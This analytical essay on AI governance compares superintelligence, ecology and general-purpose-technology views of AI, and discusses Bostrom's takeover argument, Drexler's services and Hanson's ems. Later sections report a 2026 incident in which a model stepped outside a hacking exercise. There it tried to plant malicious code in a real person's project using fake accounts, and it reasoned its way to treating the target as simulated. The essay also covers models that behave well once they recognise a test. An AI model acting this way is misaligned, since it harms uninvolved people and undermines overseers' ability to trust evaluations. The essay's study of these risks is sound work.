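# Superintelligence, AI ecology and general-purpose technology: three perspectives on what AI is, and what each implies for governance

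## Three answers to the question of what AI is

AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, as well as the effort to make those institutions produce good decisions. This definition comes from *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject. It is broad enough to include both statutes and a company's internal rule about which models to release.

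Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide what it applies to. This is fairly easy for self-driving cars. They are still cars, so traffic-safety agencies are the natural place to start, even if they need new methods of testing. AI in general has no such agency. A legislator who treats it as a product will turn to product-safety law, but the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in his literature review *AI is Like…* that this model misses risks that arise while a developer is still building a system. A legislator who treats AI as infrastructure will look instead at the cloud platforms, chip supply, energy and capital that all AI systems depend on. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) contrasts steering these resources with checking individual systems for accuracy, fairness and robustness. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI that people use in policy debate.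 In a second review, *Advanced AI Governance*, he traces disagreements about policy to different assumptions about what form advanced AI will take, who will build it and when intervention can work.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020), an essay with the same main title as the later chapter, gives a much shorter list. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. He wrote mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, many of whom had come to the subject because they worried about superintelligence. He wanted them to prepare for more conventional scenarios as well, so his typology is part of an argument about where research money and effort should go.

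The superintelligence perspective focuses on one or a few AI agents with cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans. An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals, as a program that runs a company's advertising for a year might do. For this perspective, Dafoe names the philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Superintelligence*), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark (*Life 3.0*) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (*Human Compatible*). He finds the perspective most illuminating for scenarios of fast takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it could be fast if AI systems took over the work of improving AI.

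The word "superintelligence" has since acquired an official American use that has little to do with the superintelligence perspective. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name applies to even the simplest of them. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, and that "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The superintelligence perspective uses the word in that typical sense.

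People who hold the ecology perspective expect a varied population of interacting systems, services and organisations, with no single dominant agent. Dafoe gives two examples, one grim and one fairly reassuring. In *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, machine agents have pushed biological humans out of the economy and compete with one another down to subsistence, though there was no particular moment when a superintelligence took over. In *Comprehensive AI Services*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects many superhuman but narrow services, which he thinks are more likely than one general agent and easier to build safely.

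Dafoe considers the general-purpose-technology perspective the closest of the three to what most economists and policy analysts think. A general-purpose technology supplies a valuable input to many processes and makes further inventions possible, as steam power, electricity and computers did. In this view, even fairly mundane AI with no goals of its own could change a society, for example by making surveillance cheaper or by shrinking the share of income that goes to labour.

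Dafoe also holds that superintelligence is sufficient but not necessary for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Two other routes to such a risk need no superintelligent agent. Better sensors and satellite imagery might let one state find another's hidden nuclear forces, tempting both to strike early in a crisis. Automated surveillance might make a totalitarian government nearly impossible to remove.

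Critics attack the "sufficient" half of Dafoe's claim. In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. If they are right, Dafoe's claim still holds as a conditional, but it gives nobody a reason to act. The "not necessary" half is easier to defend because it requires only that one of the other routes be possible.

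Dafoe adds that the perspectives are not mutually exclusive. Someone whose main fear is superintelligence still needs to know which countries and companies will be rich, hostile or unstable when it arrives, and studying general-purpose technologies helps with that. The 2020 list is a useful way to divide the subject, but Dafoe did not treat it as final. Dafoe's handbook chapter uses a different set of three categories: general-purpose technology, information technology and intelligence technology. Each later category is roughly a special case of the one before.

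The perspectives imply different priorities. Dafoe reasons that the more weight one gives to superintelligence, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and to help them with safety expertise and good organisation. He also thinks that giving more weight to the other perspectives widens the range of scenarios and of chances to help, and increases the need for social scientists. He recommends a diverse portfolio. One reader, commenting on the copy from the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe's Oxford institute, doubted that Manhattan Projects for superintelligence and policies to protect equality belong in the same field. Another replied that the expertise overlaps and that nobody yet knows which problems are most pressing.

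The table compares the perspectives in their typical forms. Later sections test its entries.

| | Superintelligence | Ecology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One AI agent, or a few | A population of AI systems, services and organisations | A technology and the society that adopts it |
| Source of power | Cognitive ability far beyond that of humans | Division of labour and exchange among many systems | Use across many sectors, with the inventions and reorganisation that follow |
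| Expected pace | Often sudden, through rapid self-improvement | Often gradual, with no clear moment of arrival | Gradual, over years or decades |
| Typical danger | Humans lose control to an agent with the wrong goals | Collusion, failed coordination, harm that nobody can trace | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, unstable deterrence |
| Point of oversight | Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) | The markets and protocols through which systems interact | The organisations that use AI, and the regulators of each sector |

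The row on pace is the least certain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades, while Dafoe predicts in his handbook chapter that AI will transform politics and economies faster than most earlier general-purpose technologies, although both compare AI to electricity. The ecology perspective also allows for sudden change. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect general intelligence to emerge from a network of less capable agents. They think this could happen slowly, or abruptly if someone introduces a better way of dividing tasks among the agents.

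### One company, seen three ways

Suppose a company uses AI instead of procurement staff to choose suppliers, negotiate terms and sign contracts. Parts of this already happen. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate terms and close deals while companies work out how much authority to give them. Walmart uses a negotiating agent from Pactum, which says the agent has extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers (Modern Retail, *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors*, 2026).

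Someone who holds the superintelligence perspective will ask which outcomes the system's choices steer towards. The company asked for good value, but training may have produced a preference for something close to that, such as low invoice prices. These goals conflict when the cheapest supplier is about to go bankrupt. With a modest system, a manager notices the problem and corrects it. This much is an ordinary principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. But Dafoe points out in his handbook chapter that an AI agent might also be vastly more intelligent than its principal, and then the manager may not know what questions to ask. A purchasing system also has a budget and the power to sign contracts, which are useful for almost any goal. The remedy lies mostly with whoever trained the model, who should find out what it pursues before anyone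 lets it spend money. Procurement hardly matters here, because the same model would worry the same person in a laboratory or a ministry.

On the ecology perspective, the important fact is that the suppliers have such systems too, so the company's system bargains with hundreds of others. Even if each does just what its owner asked, the sellers' systems may learn that undercutting one another lowers their profits, and prices stay high although nobody gave an order to collude. Tomašev and colleagues count collusion among the group behaviours that one cannot always predict from the properties of single agents, and they warn that responsibility is hard to trace when a decision has many contributors. Groups of agents can also gain new abilities. In their example, one agent splits a financial report among others that search the news, read company filings and run calculations, and the group produces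 an analysis that no member could produce alone. A test of the buyer's model would miss all this, so an overseer would need audit trails, reputation records and rules for the market itself. Their scheme also calls for people to verify transactions before these affect real financial systems, but a company that has just dismissed its buyers may have nobody left to do this.

From the general-purpose-technology perspective, this one company matters less than the thousands that may follow it. *The Future Of Procurement* (AlixPartners, 2026) cites a survey in which only about 5% of organisations had fully deployed AI across procurement, while 60% were planning or piloting it. AlixPartners is a consultancy with an interest in the trend, so the figures deserve some caution. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) reports that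 the products now on sale mostly take over clerical work, such as purchase orders, invoice queries and supplier paperwork. Senior buyers may therefore keep their posts while the junior jobs in which people learn the trade disappear. Large buyers may squeeze small suppliers harder, and longer payment terms are an early hint of that. Costs may also fall, which would benefit customers. None of these effects depends on an AI system having goals of its own, and responding to them is a job for labour ministries, competition authorities and the firms themselves.

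*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes misuse, accident and structural risk, all of which the same company can illustrate. Misuse is a person's unethical use of AI, as when a manager has the system invent rival bids to frighten a supplier. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as ordering ten thousand pumps instead of ten. Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and circumstances, with no single careless or malicious party to blame, as when every firm drops its human checks because its rivals have.

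In the 2020 essay, Dafoe links the superintelligence perspective mainly to misuse and accident, and the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives to structural risk. The division is loose, because he also warns that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race for superintelligence will cut corners on safety, which is a structural risk because it comes from their incentives.

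### Description, forecast and rule for action

A perspective can be a description of present AI, a forecast about future AI or a rule for how people should treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay for their own thesis, which they present as all three.

A person may accept a perspective's description of present AI, its forecast or its policy without accepting the other two. Tomašev and colleagues make an ecological forecast but state that their framework is for a future network of agents, not the present one. A purchasing manager may find that today's AI behaves much like other software and still expect superintelligence within ten years. A government with no settled forecast may require tests of the most capable models before release, a rule that fits the superintelligence perspective. Its reason may be only that it considers the burden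 of testing small compared with the harm the tests might prevent.

Evidence for the description also supports the forecast less than people tend to assume. AI's slow spread through hospitals or courts so far is evidence about the next generation of systems only if slow-moving institutions, rather than weak systems, held it back. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions did, so a breakthrough in capability would not by itself change their minds. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", reasoning that human and political choices help determine which future arrives.

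People disagree about how freely parts of these views can be combined. The newsletter describes such worldviews as tightly linked sets of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and warns that looking for a middle ground between normal technology and imminent superintelligence may produce an inconsistent jumble. But it also says that a reader can accept the case for slow economic change and doubt the case that people can keep control of AI, because the arguments barely overlap. The warning is sound for forecasts, since nobody can consistently expect AI to remake the whole economy within months and also to need decades to do it. It applies much less to Dafoe's portfolio, which spreads effort over forecasts that cannot all come true.

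## How a single AI system could come to outmatch everyone else

The superintelligence perspective rests on Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, the argument is that we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep running. A system that outthinks its overseers can do both against their wishes, and the first one to get far enough ahead may be able to overcome everyone else combined. People who reject the conclusion often accept some of these claims, so it helps to consider each one separately.

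### Goals do not follow from intelligence

The first claim, which Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be excellent at all of these and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on one island. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

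Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense, which is his reply to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache next Wednesday. This man may well be irrational, but he can plan as skilfully as anyone. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them.

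The orthogonality thesis claims only that an intelligent system could have bad goals. Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that bad goals are likely by describing how models are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, without writing down its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures who like sweet things and use contraception. This argument is much easier to dispute than the orthogonality thesis, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may pick up a good deal of what humans value. Bostrom himself thought that an AI copied from a particular human brain might inherit its motives, and training on text could have a similar but less exact effect.

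### What almost any goal makes useful

Bostrom calls the second claim instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A purchasing system that has to keep a company's costs low for ten years is more likely to succeed if it is still running in year eight. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to resist a change to its goal, since a system with a different goal would not keep costs low. More money, computing power and knowledge would also help it.

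None of this requires anything like an instinct. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" here, pointing out that most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. The tendency also has exceptions, and he lists cases in which an agent would change its own goals. For example, it might make honouring its commitments a goal in its own right so that it becomes a trustworthy partner.

The claim assumes that the system plans over long periods towards a goal beyond its current task. If the purchasing system only has to fill one order by Friday, it has little reason to keep itself running after that. Much therefore depends on what kinds of tasks people give AI systems, and on whether training on long tasks produces goals that persist after those tasks end.

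### Gaining power, and getting there first

An AI system's reason to seek power does no harm if the system is too weak to act on it. Bostrom's book therefore describes a set of "cognitive superpowers", including strategic planning, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

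In his takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It then plans in secret, behaves well while people can still stop it, and acts openly only when they no longer can. The secret phase matters most for governance. This phase requires the system to judge its own weakness correctly and to hide its plans from people who read everything it writes and can partly inspect its internal workings.

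Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The United States may have had something close to this between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic weapons, but it did not use them to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain humans in this position would not apply to artificial systems. For example, few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. A system whose goal is to have as much of something as possible would take the bet as soon as the odds were slightly better than even.

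Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that this last claim does not require one project to make a sudden leap, though many readers think it does. Even if AI improves steadily everywhere, a leading project can lengthen its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using whatever the others publish. In a period of rapid change, a lead of a year or two could be a large advantage. Kokotajlo offered this as an argument by analogy and perhaps only one consideration among many. It depends on the project being able to fund itself without selling the technology that puts it ahead.

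### If capability is spread among many systems

If five rival companies had systems of about equal ability, the claims about goals would still hold, since each system could have a goal that nobody intended and a reason to acquire resources. The claim about outthinking overseers would be much weaker, because the people overseeing one system could use the other four to check it. The last claim would fail unless some of the systems cooperated or one became far more capable than the rest.

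It is less clear whether a group of AIs counts as one system or several. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which countless AI models work together. If they are all copies of one model and share its goal, they may act as one agent. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2012 that if software agents can duplicate themselves and exchange memories, it may make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies. The argument therefore requires enough capability directed at a single goal, whether on one machine or many.

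Rival companies' systems could also fail in similar ways if the companies train them by similar methods. Five systems with the same blind spot would be poor checks on one another, though sharing a blind spot does not mean they would plot together.

### Why developers, and why before release

Someone who accepts the whole chain of reasoning will care most about the goals of the few most capable systems. The superintelligence perspective therefore focuses heavily on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Makers of ordinary products can repair defects that show up in use, but if an AI system hid its aims until it was strong enough to resist correction, its makers would discover the defect too late to repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve if something goes wrong. They add that probe builders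 at least understand how their machines work.

Most of the attention goes to the period before deployment, and some of the danger may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Tests, and the licences or pauses that some people propose, would therefore apply to the few companies that train such models.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two steps on the way to disaster: from greater capability to greater power, and from greater power to a loss of human control. They say holders of the superintelligence perspective doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they rely on alignment to block the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step by keeping capable systems from becoming powerful. They recommend giving a system access only to what its task requires, building in automatic stops and making its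 actions reversible.

### Are humans with AI the right comparison?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should measure power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and observe that modern humans have far more of it than their distant ancestors, who had nearly the same biology, because modern humans have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with a group of people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people.

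This objection is stronger against popular accounts of superintelligence than against Bostrom's, because he already compares the system with the rest of civilisation, including everybody's computers. The disagreement is over whether any system could outmatch all of that, which depends largely on what humans contribute when they work with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. Defenders of the argument can also reply that AI only makes people stronger if it acts in their interests. For example, a government that relies on an AI system to check whether its AI systems are trustworthy has not gained an independent check.

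Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They think chance and human stubbornness limit performance in both areas, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

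Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark that compares forecasts by language models and people. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) described a system built around language models that already matched superforecasters on that benchmark.

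However, these results show AI drawing level rather than outperforming, and many of the questions were not geopolitical. Alur and colleagues' system also did worse than the consensus of prediction markets on a harder set of questions, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the markets alone, as someone who favours humans working with AI would hope. All these results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the prediction may be less likely to hold than they suggest.

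In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either a human with a bonus at stake or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was better at steering people towards both right and wrong answers. Those it misled lost money, so in a small way it had persuaded them to act against their own interest.

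Taken literally, this counts against the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test because people could lose at most a £20 bonus, and they would presumably object to this one too. Losing part of a quiz bonus is much less serious than handing over the password to a power station. Still, the experiment makes it harder to believe that ordinary human persuaders are already close to the limit.

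### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He treats general machine intelligence as a myth that distracts governments from real problems of digital policy, and he finds three fallacies in it. The first is the belief that there is no limit to how general a machine's competence can become. The second is anthropomorphism, reading human desires and a will to survive into something that people built. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power.

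An essay in the magazine Persuasion makes a similar case against generality. Its author compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, a judgement that nobody can put on a scale, and adds that passing a bar exam does not make a machine a lawyer. This is a fair criticism of charts that place a mouse, Einstein and a future AI on one line. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on such a scale, because it requires only a system that is good enough at the particular things that bring power, and that system could still be hopeless at many others.

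Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism, so it is odd to accuse him of it. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, where the artist wrongly assumed that a giant insect would share his attraction to women. Bostrom argues that a machine with a goal to pursue in the future has a reason to preserve itself, and he says explicitly that it need not value survival for its own sake. Critics can fairly ask for evidence that real systems have goals in the sense his argument requires. The Persuasion essay dismisses the idea that these systems will spontaneously develop their own goals.

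The charge that the argument assumes omnipotence is the most damaging of the three. Intelligence alone does not build a factory or speed up a clinical trial, and stories of AI takeover tend to pass quickly over these practical steps. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI system can pay or deceive people to do physical work for it, as criminals and governments already do. A takeover would also require only more power than the opposition has, not unlimited power. Still, any helper might notice what the system is doing, and each physical step gives others time to respond. Mueller's objection does not rule out a takeover, but it should lower confidence that high intelligence would be enough to achieve it.

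### Do today's models pursue goals?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established method for deciding which goals a system has. Researchers had a language model steer towards a target square on a grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also found a rough map inside the model of its own position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result for programming, where researchers could read a plain-language description of the model's next sub-goal from a few of its internal components.

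These are goals in a thin sense, because somebody set a task and the model keeps track of where it is going. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) examines what happens when models choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most of the five models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly. The task was too small to show whether the models had far-reaching ambitions.

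A system might also fail in too muddled a way to carry out a takeover. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the purchasing system always picks the cheapest supplier when it should not, its incoherence is 0. If it makes a different mistake each morning, its incoherence is close to 1.

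Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times, usually with different random seeds, on models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Within one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, however, and also found that combining several attempts made the errors less erratic. A developer who wants reliable agents has every reason to remove variance, which would leave the bias.

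A test that went wrong in July 2026 is harder to explain as mere confusion. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm.

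In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough evidence, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 such additions. When the summary also contained an instruction not to attack, the model still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

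Hägele and colleagues call a failure that recurs in every run bias. The comparison is rough, because the replays began just as the model was about to act. But the model's explanations were also one-sided. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the target was real, every clearly invalid justification favoured the answer that it was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task, though their evidence for the cause is indirect. The finding also weakens the Persuasion essay's reassurance that users can click to read a chatbot's deliberations, because a biased justification may persuade the person reading it.

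The incident supports a modest version of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 created false identities without being told to, because they were useful for the task. But the testers had set its final goal, and the model showed no sign of protecting itself or of pursuing any goal after the exercise ended. It also did not outmatch its overseers. UK AISI reports that its security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic, and that staff were reviewing the model's activity within minutes and stopped the related tests. The incident provides little evidence about whether an AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would go far beyond anything the model did here.

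Such conduct has been more common in simulated hacking exercises than elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 of these exercises, and six at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. After four earlier incidents outside such exercises, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million past transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances.

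Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. The same score could come from a better-aligned model, from a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test, or from the dangerous system in Bostrom's scenario, which plans to behave well for as long as people could still stop it.

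## How many AI systems together could exceed human abilities

Bostrom's argument depends on a great deal of capability being directed at a single goal. People who hold the ecology perspective doubt that capability will be concentrated in this way. They expect AI to exceed human abilities much as a city exceeds the abilities of any one resident, through many specialised parts that trade with and build on one another. Drexler and Hanson worked out the two most detailed versions of this view. Drexler expects mostly services, while Hanson imagines a population entirely of agents. Humans fare very differently in the two worlds.

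### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what people use AI for. It defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program, to deliver a bounded result with bounded resources and time. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system takes in a text and returns it in another language. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of chemistry, law and history, but planning for next year would only make it slower and more expensive. Drexler concludes that a system can have vast knowledge without having long-term goals.

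He also distinguishes learning from competence. An engineer who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems, and AI developers routinely release systems that no longer learn after training. This separation is useful for self-driving cars, for example. A company with 10,000 cars on the road gathers experience 10,000 times as fast as it would from one. It can train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car, so no car has to modify itself and the training cost is spread over all 10,000.

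Researchers produce the general components and training methods behind new services. Developers then choose components for a particular task, train them on suitable data, test and release the result, and revise it in response to feedback. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over research and development too. Each step that AI speeds up also speeds up the work of automating the next. By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the search space. Drexler expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing what they want and judging what they get.

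Eventually, some of the services can develop new ones. If nobody has a system for designing spacecraft, these services build one. Drexler regards this ability, spread over many separate tools, as general intelligence. In his model, progress could be explosively fast without any single system improving itself. He warned that ordinary harms such as misuse and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expected.

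A client might order agents among other products, but Drexler disputes that anyone needs a general agent that rewrites itself. Such an agent would need the ability to build AI systems, and anyone who had that ability could use it directly, with the parts open to inspection. A company that buys supplies could use separate AI services to forecast prices, check suppliers' accounts, draft contracts and look for faults in the drafts, while a manager chose among the offers and signed.

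He concedes to people who worry about agents that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone having designed them to. People might also deliberately build adaptive systems to make as much money as possible. He thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that superhuman services for security and planning will arrive first and be able to contain it.

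### Hanson's population of agents

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer before anyone reaches human-level AI by another route. He calls the copy an em, short for emulation. It has the memories and habits of the person it came from, so it is a full agent. An employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times.

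Most of Hanson's conclusions follow from this copying. An employer who can add a trained worker for the price of renting a computer has no reason to pay much more. He estimates that once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people whose copies compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of hardware and upkeep costs. Because factories could then produce labour as quickly as equipment, the economy might double every few weeks. Short-lived copies would do most of the work, starting the working day fully skilled and ending or retiring when it is over.

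*Q&A With Robin Hanson* (MIT IDE, 2016) explains why humans would not simply work alongside the ems. Ordinary machines and people differ so much that each can be better at many jobs. An em is so similar to a human that if it is much better at some jobs, it is probably better at most of them. All humans would have to retire quickly, though as a group they would be rich and getting richer. Hanson advises people to secure assets or insurance beforehand. Employers could cause this displacement just by hiring the cheaper worker, without any takeover. Other writers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment.

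The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the peace would last. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that a small risk of conflict per em generation adds up to a very high risk per human generation. Suppose ems run at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, and the risk of war with humans is 0.1% per em generation. An em generation of 25 subjective years would then pass in about nine days. There would be 1,000 of them in 25 ordinary years, so the risk of war over that time would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, which lowers the risk to between 4% and 8%. Caplan also thinks the global economy will never double even once a year, because there are too many political and social bottlenecks.

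Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. That now looks unlikely, because language models have already gone much further and no ems exist. His argument about wages may still hold, since it requires only cheap copies of workers who can replace people. However, language models are a less exact replacement than ems would be because their skills are uneven, which leaves more jobs in which a human is still worth paying.

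### Why competition may favour agents

The main objection to Drexler predates his report. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also performs it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents on both price and intelligence.

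The economic part of this argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a purchasing system needs five minutes to prepare an order and a manager needs five minutes to check it. Then p is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast system would only double the number of orders completed. As AI improves, the manager accounts for a growing share of the delay. The manager may also come to contribute little. Branwen notes that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games from about 2007. He adds that people want to arrive without driving, and only settle for good directions.

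His less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. He also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool and will sometimes do better, because it can always decline to act and behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it is better not to act. It also compares only performance, leaving out the harm an agent's mistakes might cause.

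In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that work between one service that understands and another that writes. If people do combine many services, something has to assign the work, follow it over months and adapt when plans fail. Such a coordinator needs broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, which makes it look a lot like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

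Ngo also expects firms to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy one AI system proposes or on how another carries it out, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and thinks it matters more than other threats.

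The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic. In *Book Review* (2019), he compares Drexler's services to the car, the crane and the gun, three separate machines for jobs that evolution had to fit into one body. But he doubts that people can always separate thinking from agency, since even human perception involves choosing where to look. He also wonders whether agents are easier to train than services. He expects pressure to build agents eventually, because a system that only recommends plans to a human will achieve less than an agent. He says he does not understand why Drexler disagrees.

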